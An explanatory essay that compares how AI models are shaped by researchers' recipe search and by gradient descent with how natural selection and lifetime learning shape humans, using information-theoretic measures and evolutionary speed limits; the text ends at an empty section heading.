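# How much of an AI model is shaped by researchers' search and how much by gradient descent

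## What are the two loops, and why compare them?

A frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time) is a neural network, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Two processes shape the model. Gradient descent automatically changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training loss, a score for how badly the network did on its training data. The research loop is a slower cycle around gradient descent, in which researchers propose changes to how they train models, test those changes, keep some, train a model and decide whether to release it.

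Writers on AI risk often compare how these models are made with how humans evolved. Two loops also shape humans. Natural selection changed the genome over many generations without a designer, and each person's brain changes with experience over one lifetime. It isn't obvious which AI loop corresponds to evolution, and the lessons of the comparison depend on that choice and on how much each loop contributes. That contribution could be measured in computing power, selection among candidates, information stored or performance gained, and the four measures may disagree.

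### How a frontier model is made

Frontier labs publish few details of their methods, so the clearest accounts are of smaller models with open documentation. The order of work seems to be much the same for both.

Researchers first write a recipe for training the model. They choose the architecture (how many layers, which operations), the optimizer (the exact rule that turns gradients into weight changes), hyperparameters such as the size of each step, the mixture of training data, the reward functions and the order of the training stages. They also choose the distribution from which the starting weights are randomly drawn, but not the weights themselves.

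Researchers then run ablations, which are smaller training runs that each test one change to the recipe against a baseline. Gradient descent sets the weights during each run, and a person reads the results and changes the recipe. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an example from the development of a model called Steerling-8B. The pretrained model was weakest at mathematics and code, so its developers trained it further on four different data mixtures, for 10 billion tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Every mixture except the code-only one improved the model substantially, and one of them, with added code, improved it on every benchmark. The developers chose that mixture for a run of 150 billion tokens, which started again from the pretrained model, not from any of the four trial models.

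In the final training run, gradient descent changes the model's weights on a schedule that people set. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open language models that were first pretrained, or trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They were then midtrained on 100 billion tokens of more specialised data, and finally trained to handle long inputs on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size. The developers also built a collection of benchmarks to guide their decisions along the way, so evaluation starts well before the model is finished.

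Post-training turns the result into a model people can use. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) lists the usual parts: supervised learning, where the model imitates example answers; preference optimization, where it learns from comparisons between answers; and reinforcement learning, where it makes attempts and a reward function scores them. Gradient descent again makes every change to the weights. People supply the examples and rewards, and often run more ablations to choose them. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, the developers trained candidate models to choose the mixture of examples.

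After that the weights stay as they are. People test the model and decide whether to release it, train it further or shelve it. They use what they have learned in the next recipe, but they usually don't reuse the weights. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) points out that developers train each new model from scratch, though a minor release may reuse an earlier model's pretrained weights. Some of what the old model learned can also reach its successor through data, when developers use one model to write or filter training text for the next.

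Knowing whether researchers or gradient descent made a change doesn't settle how much credit each deserves for the result. *PRISM* (2026), a study of midtraining across several model families, found that adding science data at that stage led to gains of 17 to 28 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, during the reinforcement learning that followed. The data mixture mattered more in midtraining than in reinforcement learning. Gradient descent made every weight change behind those gains, but the gains depended on the data researchers had chosen for midtraining.

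### A gradient step and a generation of selection

One step of gradient descent, in its simplest form, is

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old)),

where θ is the full list of weights, L is the loss, η is the step size, and the gradient ∇L is a list of slopes, one for each weight. A slope tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly.

In a toy network with three weights, raising the first weight might raise the loss at a rate of 0.5, raising the second might lower it at a rate of 2, and raising the third might do nothing. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent would lower the first weight by 0.005, raise the second by 0.02 and leave the third unchanged. The loss would fall by about 0.04. In a real model, the same calculation covers every weight. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,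 Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) stress that for each batch of text, the procedure computes how much better or worse the predictions would have been if each of billions or trillions of parameters had been a little different. It gets all of these rates from one backward pass through the network, using only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

Natural selection has no such list. Mutations arise whether or not they help, and an animal's number of offspring doesn't show which variants in its genome mattered. A useful variant spreads because its carriers, in many combinations with other genes and over many generations, leave slightly more descendants on average. The equivalent for the toy network would be to make copies with random changes, run them all and keep the best. That works tolerably well for three weights, but with a trillion, almost any random change is in a direction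 that barely affects the loss.

Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because one score may cover a long attempt with hundreds of decisions, which is closer to counting offspring. Even there, the procedure computes how each weight affected the probability of what the model did and adjusts that weight accordingly.

Another difference is that natural selection changes a genome, which then has to build a brain, while gradient descent changes the network's parameters directly. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the genome as a narrow bottleneck that favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. They also say evolution has an advantage, because it can try entirely different ways of constructing an organism, whereas gradient descent sets parameters within a fixed structure of operations. In AI development, changes to that structure come from the research loop.

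Some theorists think the contrast between selection and gradients is overdrawn. Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* derives a formal equivalence between noisy gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness and the path of a lineage under mutation and selection. Even if the derivation holds, it concerns the direction in which a lineage moves and leaves open how many births each step requires. In Grimmer's scheme, evolution acts on the network's starting weights and learning rule, which change between training runs. The weight updates within a run correspond to the development of one individual.

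### Two ways to map AI onto biology

In a two-level search, the outer process chooses a learner or its rules, and the inner process is the learning that follows. The older mapping treats gradient descent as the outer process, comparing it to evolution and the trained model to a human. According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, this mapping underlies the main argument of the fourth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is that evolution selected humans for reproduction alone, yet humans use condoms, so training may likewise fail to produce the goals that developers train for. The mapping has support, since both processes blindly adjust inner parts to get a required outward behaviour, and both produce something intricate that nobody planned in detail.

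In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) proposed a different analogy, "genome = code". In his example of an agent that learns to play PacMan, the code for training and running the agent corresponds to the genome, training to within-lifetime learning (the changes that experience makes in a brain), and the trained agent to the way an adult thinks and acts. His table has no row for evolution because the engineers who wrote the code take its place. The table below adds that row and compares his mapping with the older one.

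| In biology | Gradient descent as evolution | Genome = code |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers |
| Genome | The weights | The training code |
| Within-lifetime learning | What the model picks up from its prompt, if anything | The training run |
| An adult's thought and action | The trained model's behaviour | The trained model's behaviour |

Byrnes also defined the view he was arguing against, by three ingredients that must all be present:

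- "Outer + Inner": people write and run an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, which searches automatically for an inner algorithm, the trained model.
- "Outer As Lead Designer": the outer algorithm does the bulk of the real design work. Tuning a handful of settings inside a program that humans wrote and understand doesn't count. The people looking at the result should have little idea how it works.
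- "Inner As AGI": the inner algorithm is by itself the artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can come to understand new subjects roughly as people do. It can answer a hard question without any further help from the outer algorithm, as a human can without waiting for more evolution.

He expected AGI to arrive with at most two of these ingredients. Without the lead-designer ingredient, automated search only adjusts settings in an algorithm that people designed, and he thought people would design learning algorithms by understanding them. Without "Inner As AGI", the outer algorithm keeps running while the system thinks, which is how he sees human learning within a lifetime.

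Commenters on the post objected that gradient descent had already produced a learning algorithm that nobody wrote, since GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could read an article and answer questions about it. Byrnes replied that this kind of learning could not expand without limit, if only because the model could take in so little text at once. That limit has since risen from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to about 65,000 in *Olmo 3*, which was far from the largest model of its day. Language models also generally answer users with their weights frozen, and their developers can explain only fragments of how they work internally. Today's models therefore look closer to having all three ingredients than his forecast suggests, although he doubted that models of this type would lead to AGI.

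The table doesn't depend on the forecast. Its best support is that evolution and gradient descent act on different things. Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, observes that evolution optimizes genes, genes specify a learning process, and only this learning process shapes a person's thinking. Gradient descent shapes the model's thinking directly, as experience does in a brain. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* reaches a similar view from an engineering perspective. It says that selection worked on the brain's architecture, initial parameters and learning rules, and that gradient descent is itself a learning rule that people picked.

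But training also does some of the work that evolution does in animals before birth. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) notes that networks often start from a random state, whereas a brain starts with innate structure. One critic of Byrnes's draft similarly argued that reinforcement learning lays out the large-scale organisation of a network, with vision in some layers and language in others, much as evolution laid out the regions of the brain. The amounts of data also support the comparison with evolution. Grimmer estimates that an unbroken line of parents and children hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would have heard 730 billion words. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens and recent models on trillions, while a common benchmark for human-scale language learning allows 100 million words. By that count, a training run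 is closer to the linguistic experience of a whole lineage than to that of one childhood, although a genome could have kept almost none of the lineage's experience.

"Genome = code" is still the better analogy because it matches processes by what they change. But it should be amended, because gradient descent does what childhood learning does and also much of what evolution does to shape innate structure.

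### What depends on the division of labour

If gradient descent is compared to evolution, the research loop has no part in the analogy, and its size makes no difference. Under "genome = code", the size of the research loop matters a great deal. If researchers tried vast numbers of recipes and kept whichever models scored best without knowing why, that would be an evolutionary process in most respects that matter, and what happened to humans would be a fair warning. If instead researchers try few variants and gradient descent does nearly everything else, a model is more like an animal with a short, hand-written genome and an enormously long education, and natural selection's record is weak evidence about it.

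Pope's argument about sudden jumps in AI ability depends on this split. If a person's brain updates twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that evolution takes one step. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died. Human abilities rose sharply once culture began to preserve some of it. Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable gain available, because they put their computing power into one big run instead of spreading it over millions of small ones that they then discard. His conclusion may or may not be right, but it relies on a claim about how developers divide their effort, which one can check.

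A research loop can also be powerful without being much like evolution. Engineers sometimes know in advance that a change will help, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they will help. An estimate therefore has to separate what researchers found by trial from what they worked out beforehand.

"Powerful" could refer to how much computing power a loop uses or to how much it determines. The four trial runs for Steerling-8B used 40 billion tokens in total, against 150 billion for the run they informed, so on this one decision the search used roughly a quarter as much computing power as the training. But the search only selected one of four options, while the training produced new values for about eight billion weights.

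## How can the work done by a search be measured?

How much the developers of Steerling-8B contributed by choosing its data mixture depends on the measure used. At least four measures are useful, but each leaves something out.

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations a process uses, is the easiest measure to estimate, and amounts of it can be added together. But it measures effort rather than results. A run that fails uses as much compute as one that works, and an idea that a researcher gets right on paper uses almost none.

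Selection bits measure how far a process narrows the possibilities. Each bit halves them, so picking one mixture out of four took two bits. The count doesn't reflect how much a choice matters. Picking between two names for a model takes one bit, and so does picking between two optimizers.

Information stored measures a process's work by the number of bits it put into the finished product. This measure favours gradient descent, which sets billions of weights, while the researchers' training recipe may be quite short. But the number of bits doesn't reflect how much they matter, since many of a model's bits can hold trivia and one line of the recipe can decide whether training works at all.

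The measure closest to what people usually mean by a process's contribution is how much worse the model performs when that process is replaced with something else. The result varies with the replacement, and it can't be divided into shares when two processes depend on each other.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky proposed a way of counting bits in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a measure of how probable each would be if nothing were optimizing. To find the optimization power behind an outcome, one adds up the probability of every outcome that ranks at least as high and takes a logarithm:

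optimization power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good).

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a process achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, so its optimization power is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. Yudkowsky thought most optimization goes far beyond this, since it would take many more than a trillion random rearrangements of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

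Because the formula uses only the ranking of solutions, one more bit can raise the solution's value a lot or hardly at all. In an example from *How to measure optimisation power*, every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half have a value of at least 0.99. One bit is enough to find one of those, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01 to the value.

The formula also leaves out effort. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that it omits the number of trials. Another later distinguished power from effort, saying that an observer can judge power from the outcome alone, while effort depends on how the searcher works and the resources each round uses. Compute is one measure of this effort.

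Sometimes there is no obvious ranking, but one can still compare two probability distributions: p, how likely each outcome is with the process running, and q, how likely it is without. The KL divergence is the average log ratio between them, weighted by p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)].

The work done by a search can be measured in bits, by how far the search shifts the probabilities of different outcomes from what they would be without it. The measure is zero if the search changes nothing. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) measures natural selection this way, against a baseline population that mutates and drifts at random but undergoes no selection. Each site in DNA holds one of four letters. If all four are equally likely without selection, and selection always produces the same one, that site contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits.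 If selection only raises the favoured letter from 25% to 40%, and the others fall to 20% each, the site contributes about 0.078 bits. A thousand such sites, if independent, would hold about 78 bits.

The two definitions agree in a simple case. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* points out that if someone draws from q until an outcome lands in some subset, and keeps that outcome, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. For the best 1% of outcomes, this is 6.6 bits, which is also Yudkowsky's figure for an outcome that only just makes the top 1%. But KL divergence counts any departure from the baseline, so a process that reliably made models worse would also score highly on it.

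### Choosing the baseline

Every figure in bits is relative to a baseline, which describes what would have happened without the process. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers could regard it as a single piece of optimization that was complete once they had written the program. But each game can also be counted separately, because the machine had to find good moves afresh each time. Gradient descent can be viewed in the same two ways. The trained weights are extremely improbable relative to a baseline of random weights, but largely to be expected if the baseline already includes the training program and the data.

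*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the distribution from which developers draw a network's starting weights as the baseline. The probability that training ends in some region of weight space is the region's probability at the start multiplied by the average factor by which training has raised the density there. If the region contains every network at least as good as the trained one, gradient descent's optimization power in Yudkowsky's sense is the negative logarithm of the region's starting probability. But researchers choose the starting distribution as part of the recipe, so they can change how many bits gradient descent appears to supply.

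The number of bits also depends on what one measures. Hledík and colleagues prove that selection can't put more bits of information into an organism's traits than into its genome, partly because different genomes can produce overlapping traits. By the same logic, training may put many more bits into a network's weights than into its behaviour.

The measured work of the research loop also depends on the baseline, which is the set of options the search is assumed to start from. Suppose a recipe has ten yes-or-no settings, which makes 1,024 combinations, and an experienced engineer would consider only eight of them. The team tests those eight and keeps the best. The choice took 10 bits if measured against all 1,024 combinations, but only 3 if measured against the engineer's eight. The other 7 bits came from what the engineer knew before the team ran any tests.

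One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is basically the entire problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, but to say how much easier, we must already know how likely a taco is in each place, which is close to what we wanted to measure. The objection seems right, and no formula removes it. When researchers select among finished runs, a run picked at random from the same batch is at least a natural baseline.

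### Keeping the best of N

Suppose a team trains N candidate models that differ only by chance, scores them and keeps the best. Identifying the winner takes log₂ N bits, or 6.6 bits for N = 100. The KL divergence of the winner's distribution from that of a single candidate is somewhat smaller.

To derive it, replace each candidate's score with its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share of possible candidates scoring lower. Whatever the scores look like, percentiles spread evenly over the interval, so their density is 1. The best of N falls below a level u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N. The winner's density is the slope of that curve, N u^(N−1). Since the baseline density is 1, the log ratio in the KL formula is log₂ N + (N−1) log₂ u. It remains to average this over possible winners, for whom ln u averages −1/N. The result is

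D = log₂ N − (N−1)/(N ln 2).

For N = 100 this is 6.64 − 1.43, or about 5.2 bits. It is less than 6.6 because the best of 100 draws may not be in the top 1%. The chance that none of them is in the top 1% is 0.99^100, or about 37%. *The power of selection* (2022) gives the rule of thumb that the best of n draws is roughly as good as something that turns up once in n draws.

The derivation assumes that candidates never tie. Many papers treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is in effect a fair coin toss where heads is the better outcome. Keeping the best of many tosses makes heads almost certain, but the resulting distribution is never more than 1 bit from that of a single toss, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is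 accurate when the same outcome is unlikely to come up twice, as with the weights of large training runs, which are practically never identical. But if developers care only whether a model passes a test that half the candidates pass, choosing from a million candidates gives them at most 1 bit.

The logarithm is a bigger limitation than the ties. OpenAI's researchers could typically move a model about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before performance on the true objective began to fall (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Moving it that far by keeping the best sample would have required about 60,000 samples. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* makes a similar point about hiring. A project can test people for the skills it needs or teach people those skills, and testing scales badly because even testing everyone alive would supply only about 33 bits.

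### One choice among many runs, or many choices in a row

Research teams can do better than this because they do much of their selection through ablations, each of which informs the next version of the recipe, and rarely train a hundred finished models and pick one. A yes-or-no test supplies at most one bit, so N successive tests supply at most N bits. A hundred ablations could in principle single out one recipe among 2^100, whereas choosing among a hundred finished runs singles out one in a hundred. Ten ablations might settle the ten settings in the earlier example, but training a finished model for every combination would take 1,024 runs.

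The limit of one bit per test follows from a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, which *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains. A policy that responds to what it observes can remove more entropy (uncertainty about a system's state, measured in bits) than any blind policy could. The extra amount is at most the mutual information between the policy's actions and the state, which is the number of bits the actions reveal about the state. A team that ignored its ablation results would be following a blind policy, and using the results can improve on that by at most the number of bits they contain.

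*The power of selection* calculates the advantage of choosing parts separately when a quality is the sum of independent parts. The best of 100 whole candidates is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the quality has two parts that account for two thirds and one third of its variance, picking the best of 100 for each part gives about 3.5 standard deviations. Picking the best of 200 whole candidates gives only about 2.7. With k equal parts, the gain is multiplied by √k. Changes to a training recipe won't always add up this way because they interact. A change that helped in a small ablation may do nothing in a larger run or alongside another change.

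Choosing candidates in sequence also takes time, and testing more of them at once saves only some of it. *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds* (2019) proves lower bounds for a class of search algorithms that learn about a problem only by scoring candidates, many at a time. On simple test problems, doubling the batch can halve the number of rounds up to a certain batch size. Past that size, the number of rounds falls only logarithmically at best. A lab with many chips would face a similar limit if it tried to replace a year of successive experiments with one huge batch, unless its researchers could also draw on their own knowledge.

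Noise reduces the information that either kind of selection supplies. *Sampling with Costs* (Skufca and ben-Avraham, 2015) notes that when assessments contain error, the apparent best of n may not be the actual best. Suppose half the variance in a batch's scores is noise, perhaps from random seeds or a small benchmark. The true quality of the apparent best of 100 is then on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 if the scores had no error. A team with perfect measurements could do as well with 16 candidates, and specifying one of 16 takes 4 bits.

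For a yes-or-no ablation with even odds beforehand, the loss is steep:

| How often the test is right | Bits per test | Bits from 100 tests, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 53 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

A test also provides less information when its result is predictable. If only one proposed change in ten helps, even a perfect test provides just 0.47 bits on average. Still, a hundred tests that are each right three times in four can provide nearly three times as many bits as choosing the best of a hundred finished runs without error.

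### Dividing credit between processes that need each other

Good figures for each loop still wouldn't show what fraction of a model's ability came from which. The recipe and the training multiply each other. Suppose a model's performance, on some scale, comes out as follows:

| | Crude recipe | Good recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Little training | 1 | 20 |
| Full training | 50 | 1,000 |

The good recipe multiplies performance by 20 and full training multiplies it by 50. If the team goes back to the crude recipe, performance falls from 1,000 to 50, a loss of 95%. If it keeps the good recipe but skips most of the training, performance falls to 20, a loss of 98%. The two losses add up to 193%, so they can't be the shares of performance due to the recipe and to training.

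If the improvements are added one at a time, the split depends on their order, because the last one gets most of the credit. The recipe adds 19 points if it comes before the training and 950 if it comes after. Averaging over both orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory, credits the recipe with about 485 points and the training with about 515. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and splits the credit 43% to 57%. Both methods are consistent, but they measure slightly different things, and both depend on the baseline. If the new recipe is compared with last year's, which would have reached 500 points with full training, removing the new research cuts performance by half rather than by 95%.

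*How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock* describes a more extreme case, in which a channel carries a million-bit message only if the sender also gives the correct 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. Knowing it therefore adds almost a million bits, even though the password contains none of the message. (The Touchette–Lloyd limit doesn't apply, because this counts message bits delivered, not entropy removed.) *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* adds that a single bit can unlock arbitrarily many, but only where the world is already set up to allow it.

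A training pipeline works the same way. Choosing between two optimizers takes one bit but can alter every weight in the model, because gradient descent uses the chosen optimizer to update them all. It would be absurd to credit the choice with all the information in the weights, or to treat its effect on performance as worth only one bit. The effects of small changes to search and gradient descent are easier to compare than the effects of removing either one. We can compare how much the model improves if the team uses a little more compute for ablations with how much it improves if the same compute goes into the final training run. In the toy case, a 10% improvement in either factor raises performance by 10%, even though one factor is 20 and the other is 50.

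## How much of the design of humans did natural selection do?

Humans had no engineers, so natural selection may have done nearly all of their design. One way to test this is to estimate how many bits of information selection has put into the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each can hold at most 2 bits, so the genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

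Natural selection has probably determined only a small part of the human genome. According to Peck and Waxman's *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025), at least 7% of the sequence is under purifying selection, meaning that small changes there usually reduce fitness (the expected number of surviving offspring). Hledík and colleagues put the share under detectable selection at less than 15%, citing a 2014 estimate of 8.2%. At 2 bits per site, 7% of the genome is about 50 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books, and 15% is about 110 megabytes.

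Counting sites this way can give too high or too low an estimate. Many selected sites hold less than 2 bits, because some changes to a gene don't alter its protein, and a regulatory sequence may work just as well in another version or a slightly different place. But many sites where selection is too weak to detect could together hold a lot of information.

Peck and Waxman use the NK model to show how far off the count can be. In this model, a mutation's effect can depend on the letters at other sites, which biologists call epistasis. The population starts with a single random genome, and selection keeps beneficial mutations until every possible change of one letter would be harmful. In the extreme case where every site interacts with every other, a genome of 5 million sites reaches this point after about 17 beneficial mutations. All 5 million sites are then under purifying selection, so the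 count gives 10 million bits. But selection has altered only about one site in 300,000, and the rest of the sequence is still random. Real genomes are presumably nowhere near that extreme, but epistasis is very common, so selection could have contributed well under 50 megabytes.

### How fast can selection add information?

Another approach is to calculate how many bits selection can add in one generation. *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would have arisen by chance. If selection spreads a beneficial allele (a variant of a gene) from one in 1,024 individuals to the whole population, it adds log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If half of every generation dies before breeding and none of the dead are carriers, the allele's share doubles each generation,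 so the spread takes ten generations and selection adds one bit in each.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had already shown that weaker selection takes longer but needs about the same number of deaths overall. Kimura pointed out that this total, the "cost of natural selection", exactly equals the information gained. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) notes that the relation holds quite generally for asexual populations but fails with recombination, the shuffling of two parents' DNA in their children.

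Kimura estimated that natural selection typically adds about 0.29 bits of genetic information per generation. He also estimated that animals had gained roughly 100 million bits, or 12 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

In 1995, Robert Worden derived a similar limit that also applies to sexual populations, and he defended it in a postscript many years later. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) measures information in an organism's traits rather than its DNA. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and later all of them have blue, the species has gained one bit. When the average pair has N offspring, the long-run gain is less than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, so the limit is about 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. The limit applies to the whole species, so gains in the eyes, immune system and brain all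 count toward it.

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay described a model with a far higher limit. Each genome has G positions, which can be good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and then the less fit half dies. Individuals differ by roughly √G good positions, which is 10,000 for a genome of 100 million bits, so removing the lower half raises the average by a similar amount. Recombination then restores the spread, so the next generation can gain just as much. Without recombination, the gain is only about one bit per generation.

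Worden rejects this result mainly because it treats fitness as a sum. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if any one of its enzymes fails, so fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. He is surely right about mutations that break something. But a product of many factors that are all close to 1 becomes a sum when we take logarithms. Many traits do seem to depend on many small genetic differences, and MacKay's assumption is better for those traits than Worden allows.

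He also imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. It would almost never arise by chance all at once, so it would have to evolve in perhaps ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. By his reckoning each stage needs about 130 generations to spread, so all ten take 1,300, which works out to 0.03 bits per generation. He can't think of any way for sex to make a variant spread faster. But his calculation applies to a single trait whose stages must come one after another. Sex can bring together variants that arose in different individuals, so hundreds of them can spread during the same 130 generations.

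Worden also objects that MacKay never properly defines information, and the objection has some merit. In a random genome, half of the 100 million positions are good by chance. If selection adds 10,000 good positions in the first generation, each position's chance of being good rises from 50% to 50.01%, and the KL divergence for the whole genome is only about 3 bits. The same increase adds more bits in later generations. After roughly 10,000 generations, when all the positions are good, the genome holds the full 100 million bits. MacKay's rate is therefore about right as an average over the whole process, but much too high for the first generation.

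### Why weak selection is so efficient

Hledík and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't depend on fitness being a sum:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C.

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 when selection affects the choice of both parents. C is the cost of selection, defined as

C = Σ x(g) w(g) log₂ w(g),

where x(g) is the share of the population with genotype g and w(g) is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. If half the population has twice the average number of offspring and the other half has none, C is ½ × 2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Each generation involves kN choices of a parent, and selection can shift the odds of each choice by C bits on average. Kimura and Worden had in effect allowed C bits for the entire population, so the new limit is higher by a factor of at least N.

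How close a population can get to this limit depends on how strong selection is. Suppose a beneficial allele appears as a single copy in an asexual population of 100. Even without any advantage, it has a 1% chance of eventually spreading to everyone through genetic drift, because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. Its spread is certain only if no one but the carrier breeds. Selection that strong gains log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6 bits, or one bit per unit of cost. Very weak selection raises the 1% chance only slightly, so it gains much less. But as selection weakens, its cost falls faster than its gain, so it gains more per unit of cost, up to 100 bits here, or N bits in a population of size N.

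Strong selection is wasteful because much of it affects how an allele spreads rather than whether it does. It forces the allele along a fast route that drift would almost never take, and the route makes no difference once everyone carries the allele. When selection is weak, drift causes most of the change in the allele's frequency, and selection only biases where it ends up. The earlier models were deterministic, so they had no drift and selection had to cause all of the change. Hledík and colleagues say this is why Kimura and Worden found much tighter limits.

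Weak selection is also better at maintaining information against mutation. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 loci (positions in the genome), each with a good and a bad allele. Every good allele raised fitness by 1%, children received a random mixture of their parents' alleles, and each allele had a 1 in 2,000 chance of mutating. The population began with good alleles at about half its loci, and selection gradually increased that share until mutation and drift balanced selection.

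At that point each locus held only 0.088 bits, which corresponds to roughly a two-in-three chance of having the good allele. A single locus would show little sign of selection, but all 1,000 together held 88 bits, so chance alone would hardly ever have produced such a population. The cost of selection was 0.0012 bits per generation, so selection maintained about 71,000 bits per unit of cost. At the same mutation rate, the paper's formula for very strong selection would allow only about 1,400.

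This efficiency depends on recombination. Watkins (2008), in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, imagines a prisoner who can send messages only by breeding flies. She chooses which flies reproduce and releases the last generation, and a friend outside catches one and reads its genome. If the flies reproduce asexually, the longest message she can maintain is roughly the logarithm of the population size, divided by the mutation rate. With recombination, the maximum length can grow with the inverse square of the mutation rate if the population is large and the genome is so long that selection only weakly determines each position. At a mutation rate of one in a million, the inverse square is a million times the inverse.

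### The 25-megabyte bound

Yudkowsky (2007) had earlier made an error involving that square in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, which tried to calculate the maximum amount of useful DNA a mammal could have. He began with the limit of about one bit of selection per generation and a copying error rate of about one in 100 million per base.

Yudkowsky then applied the rule "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills every carrier disappears at once, while one that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 individuals before it kills one. Either way, removing it takes about one death, so preserving a slightly useful base takes as much selection as preserving a vital one. Yudkowsky concluded that one bit of selection could protect no more than 100 million bases against an error rate of one in 100 million. At 2 bits per base, that is 200 million bits, or 25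 megabytes.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, and it didn't give the result he expected. A commenter, Wei Dai, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information a population could support grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that were true in general, the entire human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky withdrew his calculation in a note added to the post and suggested citing only the older evidence that genomes have some limit.

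A LessWrong wiki page on the discussion explains the mistake. Even if each mutation leads to one death, a single death can remove many mutations. When individuals carry M harmful mutations on average, the number varies between them by about √M. Removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about √M, so the population can absorb about √M new mutations per individual in each generation. A genome of L bases with error rate u per base gets uL new mutations each generation. That number can reach about √L, so L can reach about 1/u². At an error rate of one in 100 million, that is 10¹⁶ bases, millions of times the length of the human genome.

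The new limit assumes random mating and perfect removal of the least fit half, which no wild population comes near. So the argument can't rule out that humans have more than 25 megabytes of useful DNA, but its failure doesn't show that they do. The share of the genome under purifying selection is better evidence against the 25-megabyte figure. Yudkowsky's 100 million bases are about 3% of the genome, less than half of the 7% that Peck and Waxman give as a minimum.

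### Since the split from chimpanzees

The LessWrong page puts the split between the human and chimpanzee lines at five million years ago. If a generation lasts 20 years, that is 250,000 generations. Under the one-bit rule, selection could have added at most 250,000 bits to humans since then. That is 31 kilobytes, or about 5,000 words of plain text.

The other limits give very different answers:

| Rule | Bits per generation | Total over 250,000 generations |
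|---|---|---|
| Kimura's typical rate | 0.29 | 9 kilobytes |
| Worden's limit, four offspring per pair | 1 | 31 kilobytes |
| MacKay's model, genome of 100 million bits | about 10,000 | The whole genome (12.5 megabytes), in the first 10,000 generations or so |
| Bound of Hledík and colleagues, modest selection | 600 | 19 megabytes |

The last row comes from an example with a population of 10,000 and a cost of selection of 0.03 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues calculate that at this rate selection could fill 10% of the human genome in a million generations. They doubt that it did, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier adaptations.

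So neither 31 kilobytes nor 19 megabytes is an estimate of the true amount. The true amount may be closer to 31 kilobytes, but that figure is no longer a proven limit. Worden's argument about the brain depends on the lower limit. He reasons that the rapid growth of the human brain took about 2 million years, less than 1% of the time in which animal brains have evolved. At a few bits per generation for the whole body, selection could then have added at most a few percent to the design of the primate brain, so human intelligence must come mainly from more of the same circuits. That could well be right, but it no longer follows from the speed limit if the limit is hundreds of bits per generation.

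### What a lifetime adds

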